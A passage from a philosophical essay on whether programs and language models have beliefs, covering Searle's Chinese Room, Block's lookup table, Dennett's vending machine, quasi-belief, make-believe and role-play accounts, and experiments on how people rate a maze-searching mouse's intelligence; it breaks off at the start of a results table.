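Searle's best-known argument comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the symbols by their shapes and pass other symbols out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle follows the rules and passes out the Chinese for "no". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they are answers or that they are about a hamburger.

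Searle says he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program and still hasn't understood the story. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He accepts that a machine can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that thinks because of its biological powers. He leaves open whether something with a different chemistry could have the same powers.

The intentional stance works perfectly for the people outside Searle's Chinese room. They expect the answer "no" to a question about a story because they assume that whoever is in the room has understood the story. If Searle is right, their predictions are reliable but their assumption is false, which interpretivism says cannot happen.

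An interpretivist can answer that the room as a whole understands Chinese, and that Searle looked for understanding in only one part of it. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the system had no parts outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But the interpretivist can find two patterns in the behaviour of a man who has done this. In English he says that he knows no Chinese, while in Chinese he answers questions about hamburgers, and each pattern supports its own predictions. Searle thought it absurd that he would then contain a second mind that understood Chinese, and the argument depends on how far we trust that reaction.

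In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block gives a reason for caution in judging that a system has no mind. He had earlier suggested that a robot controlled by an army of people would have no mind. William Lycan replied that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule could stand in a person's sensory cortex, see only molecules bouncing about, and find it absurd that this was anybody's experience. Block thinks that examples with a single operator, such as Searle's room, avoid this problem because they don't have so many details that the observer loses sight of the whole, but he admits that such reactions are easy to manipulate. He also doesn't accept Searle's general conclusion. He thinks that some systems with a symbol-manipulating person inside them would be intelligent, depending on whether the systems' states affect one another as ours do.

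### As-if intentionality

In the same paper, Searle attacked McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He asked readers to think hard about what it would take for a lump of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, dogmatic or hesitant. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to both fails to explain what is special about minds.

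Dennett's improved thermostat partly answers this objection. An ordinary thermostat can't believe anything hesitantly, but one that compares a thermometer reading with the sight of people shivering could be more or less sure that the room was cold. Searle would reply that the device still only appears to have beliefs.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle uses the word "thirsty" to distinguish three kinds of attribution. A man who says he is thirsty reports a state he is really in, and Searle says this state has intrinsic intentionality, his name for original intentionality. A French sentence can mean that somebody is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the man says his lawn is thirsty because he hasn't watered it for a week, he is speaking figuratively. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and doesn't count it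 as intentionality at all.

Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, shows how freely people can change derived meaning. We could decide that the name "McCarthy" will now stand for Noam Chomsky, but we can't decide in the same way what somebody's thoughts are about.

Searle argues that if we don't distinguish things that only behave as if they had minds from things that really have them, we will find minds everywhere, because even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Dennett excludes lecterns because treating one as an agent predicts nothing we didn't already know. That test doesn't clearly exclude water or lightning, since someone who knows no physics may learn a little by treating them as agents.

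Bennett's test is stricter. It requires a mental explanation to unite otherwise separate episodes, and he wants Dennett to attribute beliefs only to things that pass it. He accepts that this is a matter of degree, but says that some things can still fail entirely. An interpretivist who adopted this test could agree with Searle about thermostats and lawns and still disagree with him about chess programs.

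### A vending machine in Panama

Searle takes it for granted that people have original intentionality. Dennett denies this in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), where he describes a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A coin with the right physical properties puts the machine into a state he calls Q, which means roughly that a quarter has gone in. If a worthless metal disc puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake.

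The owners then install the machine in Panama because it detects quarter-balboas, which are so similar to US quarters that the machine can't tell them apart. State Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and if a US quarter puts the machine into Q, that is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but Q's meaning has, because it depends on the job that people have chosen the machine to do.

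Searle can accept all of this, because he agrees that the states of machines have only derived meaning. Dennett argues that people are in the same position as the drinks machine. He imagines somebody who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect his capsule. The builder can't foresee what will happen as the robot finds energy, avoids danger and deals with other robots, so he enables it to work out its own plans. On Searle's view, whatever the robot means or wants still derives from its builder. But Dennett says that we are related to our genes as the robot is to its builder, since natural selection shaped us to preserve them. So if the robot's meanings are derived, ours are too, and if ours are still real, being derived doesn't show that a machine's meanings are unreal.

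Searle replies that natural selection has no purposes to pass on, because genes, unlike the sleeper, don't want anything. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he credits Darwin with removing purpose from the explanation of how species arose. In his view, saying that evolution designed us for something is as figurative as saying that a lawn is thirsty, and a real thirst can't get its meaning from a figure of speech. He also thinks that a man is thirsty whether or not anybody interprets him that way, so there is no need to look for a source of the thirst's meaning.

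Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind, and he thinks this supports his case. If a mindless process can produce creatures whose thoughts mean something, meaning doesn't have to start with a mind that already has it. But then it is odd to call the meaning of those thoughts "derived", because there was no earlier mind to derive it from.

Dennett treats two claims as one, and Bennett accepts only the first. The first is that an animal's beliefs depend partly on its relations to its surroundings, including how it would behave in other circumstances, so we couldn't discover them by studying the animal alone. The second is that the animal's beliefs must also derive from the purposes of something else, such as natural selection. Against this, Bennett points out that people attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. If he is right,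 we can learn less about people from the vending machine than Dennett hoped. But Bennett's account doesn't support Searle's view of machines either, because it makes a system's behaviour matter more than its origin. On this account, a program's beliefs would not be merely borrowed from its engineers just because they built it.

### Block's lookup table

Searle says little about the rules he follows, but Block specifies how his 1981 machine works, which makes it a sharper test of interpretivism. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second person's sentences make sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a string that begins with it and prints the next sentence. After the judge's second remark, it finds a string that begins with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth. Another version stores the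 conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to everything the judge might say at each point. Block suggests the programmers could keep the replies consistent by imagining how one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would answer.

A judge could predict this machine from the intentional stance as well as she could predict Aunt Bertha. If she mentions that her name is Ruth and forty minutes later asks the machine to repeat it, she will expect it to have remembered. It will give the right name, because the programmers have stored a suitable reply for every way the conversation might have gone. Block extends the idea to a robot that acts in the world. He argues that an intelligent being's senses could have a finite number of possible inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list the right response to each sequence. A judge could then use the stance to predict the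 robot as reliably and voluminously as Dennett requires.

Yet Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others, and he adds in a note that the machine has no mental states. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, says that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with its conclusion. Experimenters have since tested a story inspired by the machine on ordinary people. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

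An interpretivist might reply that the judge has found a real mind, but that it belongs to the programmers. Block's own comparison suggests this reply. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who assumes that Jones plays brilliantly will predict his moves well, but only because she is predicting the grandmasters. Block rejects the reply on the grounds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers. In his view, it lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary.

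Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour is unintelligent. He accepts that a mind unlike ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information very differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny their intelligence.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Anyone who argues this has to say which behaviour shows the lack of intelligence. The machine will run out of replies after an hour, but Block says that programmers could prepare a table for a test of any fixed length, and that no person could keep going for five hundred years either.

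### The size of the table

Block's estimate starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1,500, possible strings. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The tree is smaller, because it needs only one reply to each remark. If fifty of the 100 sentences are the judge's, it has (10^15)^50, or 10^750, complete branches. This figure is too low, because the machine must also have replies ready for any nonsense the judge types.

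McDermott lets the judge type up to 85 words at a time, drawn mainly from the 10,000 most common, and calculates that there are about 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks. The observable universe could be divided into only about 2 × 10^185 cubes as wide as the Planck length, which is far smaller than a proton, so a list of the judge's possible opening remarks would not fit into it. Fifty such turns would give more than 10^18,000 possible conversations, although McDermott puts the total at about 10^17,500.

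A smaller table would fail almost at once. A table with 10^24 entries could hold a reply to each of Block's 10^15 sensible openings, but there would be 10^30 possibilities after the judge's second remark, and the table would lack replies to nearly all of them.

### The reply that no such machine could exist

Whether the table's impossible size matters depends on what interpretivists are claiming. Block says his machine only has to be logically possible, because a claim about what intelligence is must hold in possible cases as well as actual ones. We could refute the claim that a bachelor is a man who lives alone by describing a married lighthouse keeper who lives alone, even if no lighthouse keeper had ever married. Dennett says that being predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a true believer. This also seems to be a claim about what belief is, and if so, Block's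 machine counts against it.

If interpretivists are talking only about systems we might actually meet, the table is no counterexample. This is why Proudfoot limits Turing's criterion to the actual world, a reading McDermott quotes from her earlier work with Jack Copeland. A real program could not hold an hour's open conversation by looking up whole conversations, so it would have to work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. Good conversation would then be evidence of a rich internal organisation, which researchers can also look for directly in language models.

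Dennett responded by changing the definition. He commented on an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, and Block reports that Dennett wanted to count a system as intelligent only if it gives sensible responses in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each extra step multiplies the resources the system needs. Block replied that Dennett had conceded the main point, because his new condition concerns what goes on inside the system. He added that human brains may only postpone the explosion.

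Block also described a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needn't cause a combinatorial explosion. He thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent, though he admits he hasn't completed the argument for this. An interpretivist could answer that the computer reproduces everything that goes on in you, so it is much less obviously mindless than the lookup table.

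Block is right that Dennett made a concession, but it weakens his position less than it would weaken a strict behaviourist's. In *True Believers*, Dennett already holds that a system needs a rich internal organisation to be predictable in enough ways. If he makes that organisation part of the definition of belief, he avoids Block's example, but he can no longer say that believing is just being predictable.

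McDermott questions whether the table is mindless. Suppose cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could turn it into a table of everything it would say, much as programmers sometimes speed up a calculation by storing its results in advance. McDermott argues that we should credit this optimised version with whatever mental states we credited to the original. He thinks people dismiss the machine because they concentrate on the simple lookup routine and ignore the table.

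The argument is open to doubt, because optimising a program can remove what interested us about it. A printed multiplication table gives the same answers as a child who has learned to multiply, but the table doesn't multiply anything. McDermott concludes only that we can't dismiss the possibility of an intelligent table out of hand, which is reasonable given that the table would be too large for anyone to picture.

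### Which arguments confuse usefulness with possession

An engineer makes the mistake that the critics describe if she concludes that the route planner must have beliefs because she can't repair it without asking what it believes. The dispatcher's colleague would make the same mistake if she argued that the planner must have reasons because she can't see its cleverness any other way. The colleague can accept the judgement claim without drawing that conclusion.

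McCarthy avoids the mistake by setting one standard for when an attribution is useful and another for when it is legitimate. Searle may be right that McCarthy's standard of legitimacy is too easy to meet, but that is a different fault. List avoids the mistake by treating the indispensability of talk about beliefs as evidence that a system is an agent, and evidence can be good without being conclusive. Block's table would fool him, but nobody will ever encounter one. The electrician example is a more practical warning. Before we treat our need for the intentional stance as evidence about a program, we should check that we don't need it merely because we don't know how the program works.

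Interpretivists distinguish a useful attribution from a mind, but they hold that having beliefs consists in being predictable in the right way. If the route planner is predictable in that way, it has beliefs. Interpretivists have to defend this account of belief, however, and Block's machine is a good reason to reject it unless they add a condition about how the system works inside.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a useful attribution is merely useful. We predict our friends' behaviour by attributing beliefs to them, and our friends do have beliefs. To show that a program has none, a critic needs a further argument, such as the Chinese Room. Someone who finds neither side convincing can still predict the route planner's behaviour by attributing to it what the philosopher David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted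 as believing something, whether or not it really believes anything.

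## Using mental language without claiming a mind

Chalmers coined "quasi-belief" so that people could describe programs in mental terms without first settling whether programs have minds. Describing language models in these terms is controversial. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls people who accept at least some such descriptions inflationists, and people who reject them all deflationists. Several philosophers have looked for a way to use the descriptions without accepting everything they normally imply.

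Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to update a settings file. The agent looks in the wrong folder, gets an error message and starts writing a new file from scratch. The programmer tells a colleague, "The model thinks the file is missing." He now understands why a second file is about to appear, and he knows he can prevent it by telling the agent where the first one is. Her remark is useful, but philosophers disagree about what it asserts.

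### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that language models have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if an appropriate scheme lets us interpret its behaviour as believing it. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but they are offering a theory of what belief is, which may be wrong. Chalmers is only stipulating how he will use a new term, so a counterexample can't refute his definition. He can accept that Block's lookup table quasi-believes that the judge's name is Ruth without crediting the table with a mind.

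On this account, the programmer's remark means that the agent is behaving as it would if it believed the file was missing. The agent is writing a replacement and would presumably stop if somebody gave it the right path. If so, the remark is literally true. It would be false if the agent had found the file and was replacing it because the user had asked for a new one.

People have quasi-beliefs as well as beliefs, because their behaviour is interpretable too, so "quasi" does not mean "fake". Saying that a model has *only* quasi-beliefs adds a claim that Chalmers doesn't make. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a way of assessing AI consciousness, stresses this neutrality and gives a reason to investigate further. A language model learned to talk like a person by imitating people, whereas an animal that behaves as if it is in pain did not learn to do so by imitating creatures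 in pain. The model's sounding like a believer is therefore weaker evidence that it is organised like one.

Simple systems can have quasi-beliefs too. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon complains that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could quasi-desire to know more about its user, so the term doesn't capture what seems different about language models. The complaint is fair if we want to know what these models are like, but Chalmers introduced the term to set part of that question aside.

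Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to act as a villain will immediately profess different values, and Congdon thinks we are then describing a prediction of what text suits the context, not a psychological state. Chalmers answers worries about instability by saying that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a model may lack quasi-beliefs on topics where it is inconsistent. Both could be right about the coding agent. An instruction to play a villain might change what the agent says about honesty without changing which folder it opens. So the objection seems to weaken claims about a model's values more than claims about where it takes a file to be.

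Congdon prefers to say that AI systems "predict" and "steer", terms he takes from a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But if we expect the same behaviour whether we say the model "predicts" or "thinks" that the file isn't there, we have mostly changed the vocabulary, as McCarthy's engineer does when she refers to a stored estimate.

### Make-believe

Mallory (2023) begins *Fictionalism about Chatbots* with a puzzle about language. Many philosophers think that words mean something only if the speaker intends to communicate, or has the right causal connection to what the words refer to, or follows social conventions that she could have chosen to break. Mallory argues that, on these theories, the outputs of chatbots at the time were meaningless, even though people learned film times and capital cities from them.

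To explain this, Mallory borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. A prop is an object whose real properties determine what the players of a game should imagine. If a child is pretending that her doll is a baby and the doll is lying on the floor, she imagines a baby lying on the floor. A prop doesn't have to be made for that purpose. An actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, and Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which people could read and enjoy. Mallory thinks that chatbot outputs are props of this kind. In his view they are literally meaningless, but in the game a fictional character has said something.

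We usually care about props because of the story, but in what Walton calls prop-oriented make-believe, we use the story to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory treats the sentence "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" similarly. He considers it literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything, but the listener can set aside the idea that Siri says things and still learn when the film is on.

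Mallory's account is about what chatbots say, but it also extends to claims about what they think. If the model has no thoughts, the programmer's remark is literally false but true within the game of make-believe. Her colleague can ignore the imaginary thinker and still learn why a second file is appearing.

The rival explanation is that people who talk to chatbots are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, said that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He took this as delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had believed she was talking to a new kind of person, she would have had other worries, such as whether it was right to switch the computer off at night. He thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and that she wanted privacy while typing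 about personal matters.

This is a more plausible account of the secretary than Weizenbaum's. But delusion and make-believe aren't the only possibilities, because many people may use a chatbot without forming any view about whether it means what it says. Mallory also argues that we need make-believe to use a pocket calculator, since we have to treat the marks on its screen as numerals. We do have to, but we can do so without imagining that anybody is telling us the answer.

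Philosophers also disagree about whether language models' outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they are, because literal meaning requires certain intentions, which the models can't plausibly have. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) objects that anyone who says a machine merely simulates conversation has already assumed that conversation requires subjective properties the machine lacks. A person who feigns illness isn't ill, but a person who plays chess without caring about the result has still played chess, and it isn't obvious which of these conversation resembles. Mallory's approach could still work even if he is wrong about meaning, since the words might have their ordinary English meaning while the speaker remained a fiction.

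### Frankish's chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) is willing to say that language models have beliefs. He distinguishes deep theories, which treat beliefs as particular states inside a brain or processor, from shallow ones such as Dennett's, which treat having a belief as being disposed to act in suitable ways. He adopts a shallow theory, partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt. On his account, the programmer's remark can be literally true, so she doesn't need to add "quasi" or treat it as make-believe.

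To show that attributing beliefs helps with prediction, Frankish asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then replied to further questions that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author was married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. From the design stance, we could predict only that it would reply appropriately, which we could also predict of a model trained on a language we don't know.

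This was an informal test, and in another trial the model said that Balzac was married in Paris. Someone could also have predicted the Berdychiv answers from the facts alone, without considering what the model believed. Attributing a belief to the model is more useful when the model is wrong. To predict what the model would tell Sally after it answered Paris, we would have to keep track of its mistake. Likewise, the coding agent's behaviour makes no sense to someone who knows only that the file exists.

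Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires. People tell one another things because they have needs that they can't meet without cooperation, but a language model has no needs. He therefore attributes to it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, and any smaller desires that serve that one. The game's one player receives text from an unknown source and must give a reply that is cooperative by human standards, that is, informative, truthful, relevant and clear. When the model says that the file is missing, it is making a move in the game rather than trying to inform anybody. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

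The difference between wanting to inform a user and wanting to produce an informative reply may be smaller than Frankish suggests. He suspects that describing the model's beliefs as about Balzac is equivalent to describing them as only about sentences containing Balzac's name, because both descriptions predict the same replies. A critic could say the same about the two descriptions of its desires. Frankish can answer that people differ from chatbots because their speech is connected to a great deal of other behaviour that the chat game doesn't explain. But this answer also suggests that a coding agent may have more desires than a chatbot. The agent searches folders, edits files and reruns a failed test, and "it wants the test to pass" predicts these actions better than "it wants to chat".

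### Shanahan on role play

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan calls remarks such as "My phone thinks we're in the car park" harmless shorthand, because nobody takes them seriously enough to, say, ask a watch to get it right next time. The risk is greater with language models. The published version of the paper (Shanahan, 2024) warns that talking to one can create the illusion of being with a thinking creature.

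In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing a language model's conversation as role play. We can then attribute beliefs to the character and leave open what, if anything, the model believes. The programmer's remark would mean that the model is playing an assistant who thinks the file is missing. In this account the model plays the part, whereas in Mallory's the user does the pretending and the chatbot is her prop.

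The role-play account explains Congdon's villain well. When the prompt changes the character, we should expect the beliefs to change too, just as we do when an actor changes parts. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, adds that a model may play a range of characters at once. For example, if nothing in a conversation has indicated whether the assistant is patient or irritable, the next reply could fit either, so it may not yet be settled what the character is like. Shanahan also asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of such "mere" simulacra as conscious. Later that year, a footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) described the earlier role-play proposal as a way to use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

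Role play describes what models say better than it describes what agents do, because agents' actions have real consequences. An actor who plays a surgeon doesn't remove anyone's appendix, but an agent playing a helpful programmer does create files on the disk. We can still predict these actions from the character's beliefs.

### The case against mental language

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) think that mental language often misleads people even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Fluent, responsive text gives the impression of a mind behind it, and knowing that the source is a program may not remove that impression. They call this linguistic pareidolia and compare it to seeing faces in clouds.

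Freire and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that calling the intermediate text a model produces before its answer "reasoning" or a "chain of thought" has led researchers to overestimate the models and pursue questionable lines of research. Freire and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who recommends saying that a system's output contains an answer rather than that the system knows it.

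The evidence that mental language itself causes harm is limited. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, but the study couldn't show that this belief was the cause. People who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to take its advice. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, people did worse on a reasoning test when an AI assistant gave them faulty advice, and consulting the assistant made them more confident even when its advice was wrong. That shows a danger in relying on AI, but Shaw and Nave didn't test whether humanlike language contributed to it. Petersen and Almor provide more direct evidence. They found that describing a system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

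Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, considers the intentional stance toward language models false. He says that nothing happens inside them except digital electronics, and that "the intelligence of AI is in the human interpretation of its outputs". The first claim doesn't show that the stance is false, for the reason Rapaport gave about brains that only fire neurons. Worden also describes the stance as a belief that the model has mental states like ours. Chalmers, Mallory and Shanahan all offer ways to take the stance without that belief, so Worden needs to show that people can't separate the two.

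Worden's argument about testing is harder to answer. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous list of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know it works in those 120 cases, but we have no theory that would justify trusting it in the next one. He thinks neural networks are in the same position, because the only complete theory of one is a list of billions of connection strengths, which we can use only by running the network. If he is right, a programmer who has seen the model act on what it "thinks" a hundred times still can't be sure it will do so again. We have no workable theory of one another's brains either, but we have far more experience of how people go wrong.

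### What plainer language leaves out

Following Mitchell's advice, the programmer might say, "The model's output contains the statement that the file is missing." This is accurate if the model produced that statement, but it tells her colleague less about what he needs to know, which is what the agent will do next and what would change that. A model could print the statement and then open the file anyway, or it could write a replacement without mentioning the original.

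She could give him that information without mental terms by saying that an error message has put the agent into a state that makes it act in ways that would be appropriate if there were no file, and that it will probably leave this state if someone gives it the correct path. But this is a long way of saying that the agent quasi-believes the file is missing. To avoid mental language, it seems she must either leave out information or use more words. Frankish goes further, saying that the intentional stance is the only way to interact with a language model "in any interesting way".

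The two sides are closer than they seem, since Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as useful shorthand when the speaker makes the scope of those terms clear. "Thinks" is probably safe between two programmers looking for a file. It is riskier in an advertisement, because readers can't tell whether it means more than that the product behaves in a certain way.

### Whether pretending is enough to see intelligence

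The dispatcher's colleague says she can see that a detour is clever only by treating the route planner as having knowledge and reasons. These accounts let her say so without crediting the planner with a mind. She can judge the detour good relative to the planner's quasi-desires and quasi-beliefs, or she can pretend that the planner knows about the flood. If either is enough, the judgement claim could be true, and we might have to take the intentional stance toward every clever program, without learning anything about whether programs have minds.

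It is less clear whether the intelligence the colleague sees is the planner's own. Mallory compares a chatbot's competence with Sherlock Holmes's intelligence, which depended on what Arthur Conan Doyle knew. A reader who admires Holmes hasn't discovered an intelligent detective. But Conan Doyle could arrange every crime so that Holmes would solve it. The route planner's detours get vans to their destinations despite floods that nobody arranged to suit it, even if the colleague is only pretending that the planner has reasons.

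This is also a problem for Worden's view that the intelligence lies in our interpretation. We could try to interpret a device that picked roads at random as a clever planner, but it would soon send the vans to the wrong towns. The interpretation works for one device and not for the other, so the difference must come partly from the devices.

If intelligence consists in having thought or reason, as Block understands it, then the colleague has learned by pretending only that the planner behaves *as if* it were intelligent. To judge that it is intelligent, she would have to believe that it really thinks. So pretending is enough only if calling behaviour intelligent means that it is good relative to certain goals and information, whether or not anybody has those goals or that information in mind.

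The judgement claim could also be true only because it is trivial. If using a calculator involves make-believe, as Mallory thinks, then so does marking a model's answers, and nobody can test a model without taking something like the intentional stance. The critics who judge by results would then be wrong, but only because "pretending" was broad enough to include ordinary reading. The claim is more interesting if it means that observers must use the program's supposed goals and information to assess what it does.

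### Relying on a pretence

People can make reliable predictions from beliefs they know to be fictional. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Each keeps track of what both characters believe and want, so Roberta can usually predict what Callum will have Cadenza do. She also knows that Callum wants to keep the game going and enjoy it. If Cadenza does something out of character, she can consider whether Callum is tired or has forgotten the plot.

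Someone who treats a language model as a character has no equivalent of Callum to fall back on. When the model does something out of character, she has to consider its training, its instructions and the text it was given, as the programmer does when she checks which folder the agent searched. She can switch between the pretence and the design as often as she needs to.

A pretence can also mislead the programmer if she carries it too far, even if she never believes that the agent has a mind. A traveller can find Crotone by picturing Italy as a boot, but shouldn't expect to find a matching boot nearby. Similarly, the programmer might show the agent the right folder on Monday and assume on Tuesday that it still knows where the file is, because a person would. If the agent kept nothing from Monday's session, it may look in the wrong folder again.

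Other people do come to believe that a model has a mind. Congdon quotes Chalmers's report of hundreds of emails from people who have talked to a language model for a long time. They often give it a name such as Aura, say that it has beliefs and projects of its own, and become convinced that it is conscious. We can't tell from the emails how many users this happens to, or how many of them began by pretending. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's prediction that millions of users will soon make this mistake because they have the illusion of talking to one lasting companion. One proposed remedy is encouraging users to think of models as playing roles, but *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* doubts that this would help more than marginally if the problem is as serious as Birch fears.

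Shanahan takes the fact that nobody asks a watch to do better as a sign that describing it in mental language is harmless. That sign doesn't work for language models, because people do tell them to try again more carefully, and the next answer may well be better. Mallory has a more useful test, which is to look at what else the person does. A programmer who says that the model thinks the file is missing, then checks the disk herself and closes the session without unease, is probably not deluded.

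But she is doing more than pretending. She expects the agent to keep writing the new file, and she acts on that expectation by sending it the correct path. To rely on the pretence, she has to actually believe that the agent will keep behaving as if the file were missing until something corrects it. This is very close to believing that the agent has a quasi-belief, and she can be wrong about it whether or not the agent has a mind.

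## How people actually judge whether an agent is intelligent

The judgement claim is about observers, so psychologists can test it. They can show people an agent, ask how intelligent it is, and find out what the answers depend on. If the ratings depend on what the agent was trying to do and what it could have known, people are probably using the intentional stance. If the ratings depend only on results, or on what people read in the agent's code, then some people judge in the ways the critics describe. These experiments can't show that people *must* judge in a certain way, but finding a group of people who judged intelligence competently without crediting the agent with goals or knowledge would be strong evidence against the claim.

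### A mouse looking for a treat

In *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues showed people animations of a mouse searching a maze for a treat and asked them to rate the mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. Viewers saw the maze from above, with the squares the mouse hadn't seen yet shown as dark. The mouse knew the layout but not where the treat was, and any dark square was equally likely to hide it.

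Suppose a mouse in a corridor is looking for a treat hidden in one of nine dark squares. Three are in a small room two steps to its left, and six are in a large room five steps to its right. The mouse can see a whole room from the doorway. If it tries the small room first, it has a one in three chance of seeing the treat after two steps. Otherwise it must turn back and go to the large room, for a total of nine steps. The average is about 6.7 steps. If it tries the large room first, it needs either five steps or twelve, with an average of about 7.3, so the small room is the better first choice. But if the treat is in the large room, a mouse that makes the better choice takes nine steps instead of five.

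An observer who judges by outcome will prefer the mouse that took five steps, while one who judges by plans will prefer the other mouse, but only if she assumes that the mice want the treat and don't know where it is. If she thought they could smell it, she would consider the short route clever and the long one stupid. If she thought they were only exercising, she would have no reason to prefer either.

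Kryven and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Their ideal mouse keeps a probability for every square where the treat might be, updates it after each step, and moves in the direction with the highest value. Finding the treat sooner is worth more. Kryven's doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence* (2018), develops the same work and gives an example in which each further step reduces the value of finding the treat by 30 per cent. Going east is then worth 0.148 and going south 0.093, so the mouse goes east.

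Real mice and people fall short of this ideal, and the model allows for three kinds of departure. A mouse may occasionally pick a worse direction, which the model treats as random noise. It may forget which squares it has checked and go back to them. Or it may start with a correct hint about where the treat is. The hint represents luck, because a mouse that guessed right would take the same path. The model observer infers from a path which combination of departures most probably produced it, then ranks the mouse by how well a mouse of that kind would do, on average, over many randomly generated mazes.

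This planning score resembles Legg and Hutter's measure in that it is an average of results. Kryven makes the connection explicit by defining efficiency as the expected value of the outcome. A critic who judges by results could therefore accept the score. But the observer sees only one run through one maze, so she has to estimate the average from the route. She does this by asking what sort of planner would have taken that route, given its goal and what it had seen.

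### Most people preferred a good plan to a lucky result

In the first experiment, 12 people at the University of Waterloo each rated 30 animations. Mice that planned well got almost the same average rating whether they found the treat quickly (4.7) or after a long search (4.6). Mice with a hint got 3.9, although in half of the mazes they could finish in fewer steps than a good planner. An inefficient mouse that seemed to wander at random got 1.6. The planning score accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the number of moves and the number of times the mouse returned to a square together accounted for 32 per cent.

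The ratings of forgetful mice complicate the idea that a move is intelligent if it is good given what the mover knows. A mouse that has forgotten what is in a room has good reason to look again, yet people rated mice that were both noisy and forgetful at 3.0 and mice that were only noisy at 4.1. Kryven suggests that observers could still see the squares the mouse had uncovered and probably assumed the mouse could see them too. In that case, they credited it with knowledge it didn't have. They may instead have understood that it had forgotten and thought that a good memory is part of being intelligent.

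The second experiment had 30 participants, recruited online, and 40 animations. About half of the animations stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat. This time moves and revisits accounted for the ratings about as well as planning did (36 per cent against 35). But the participants had not all judged in the same way. A statistical analysis sorted them into two groups, with these average ratings:

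| What the mouse did | People who judged by plan | People who judged by outcome |
|---|---|---|
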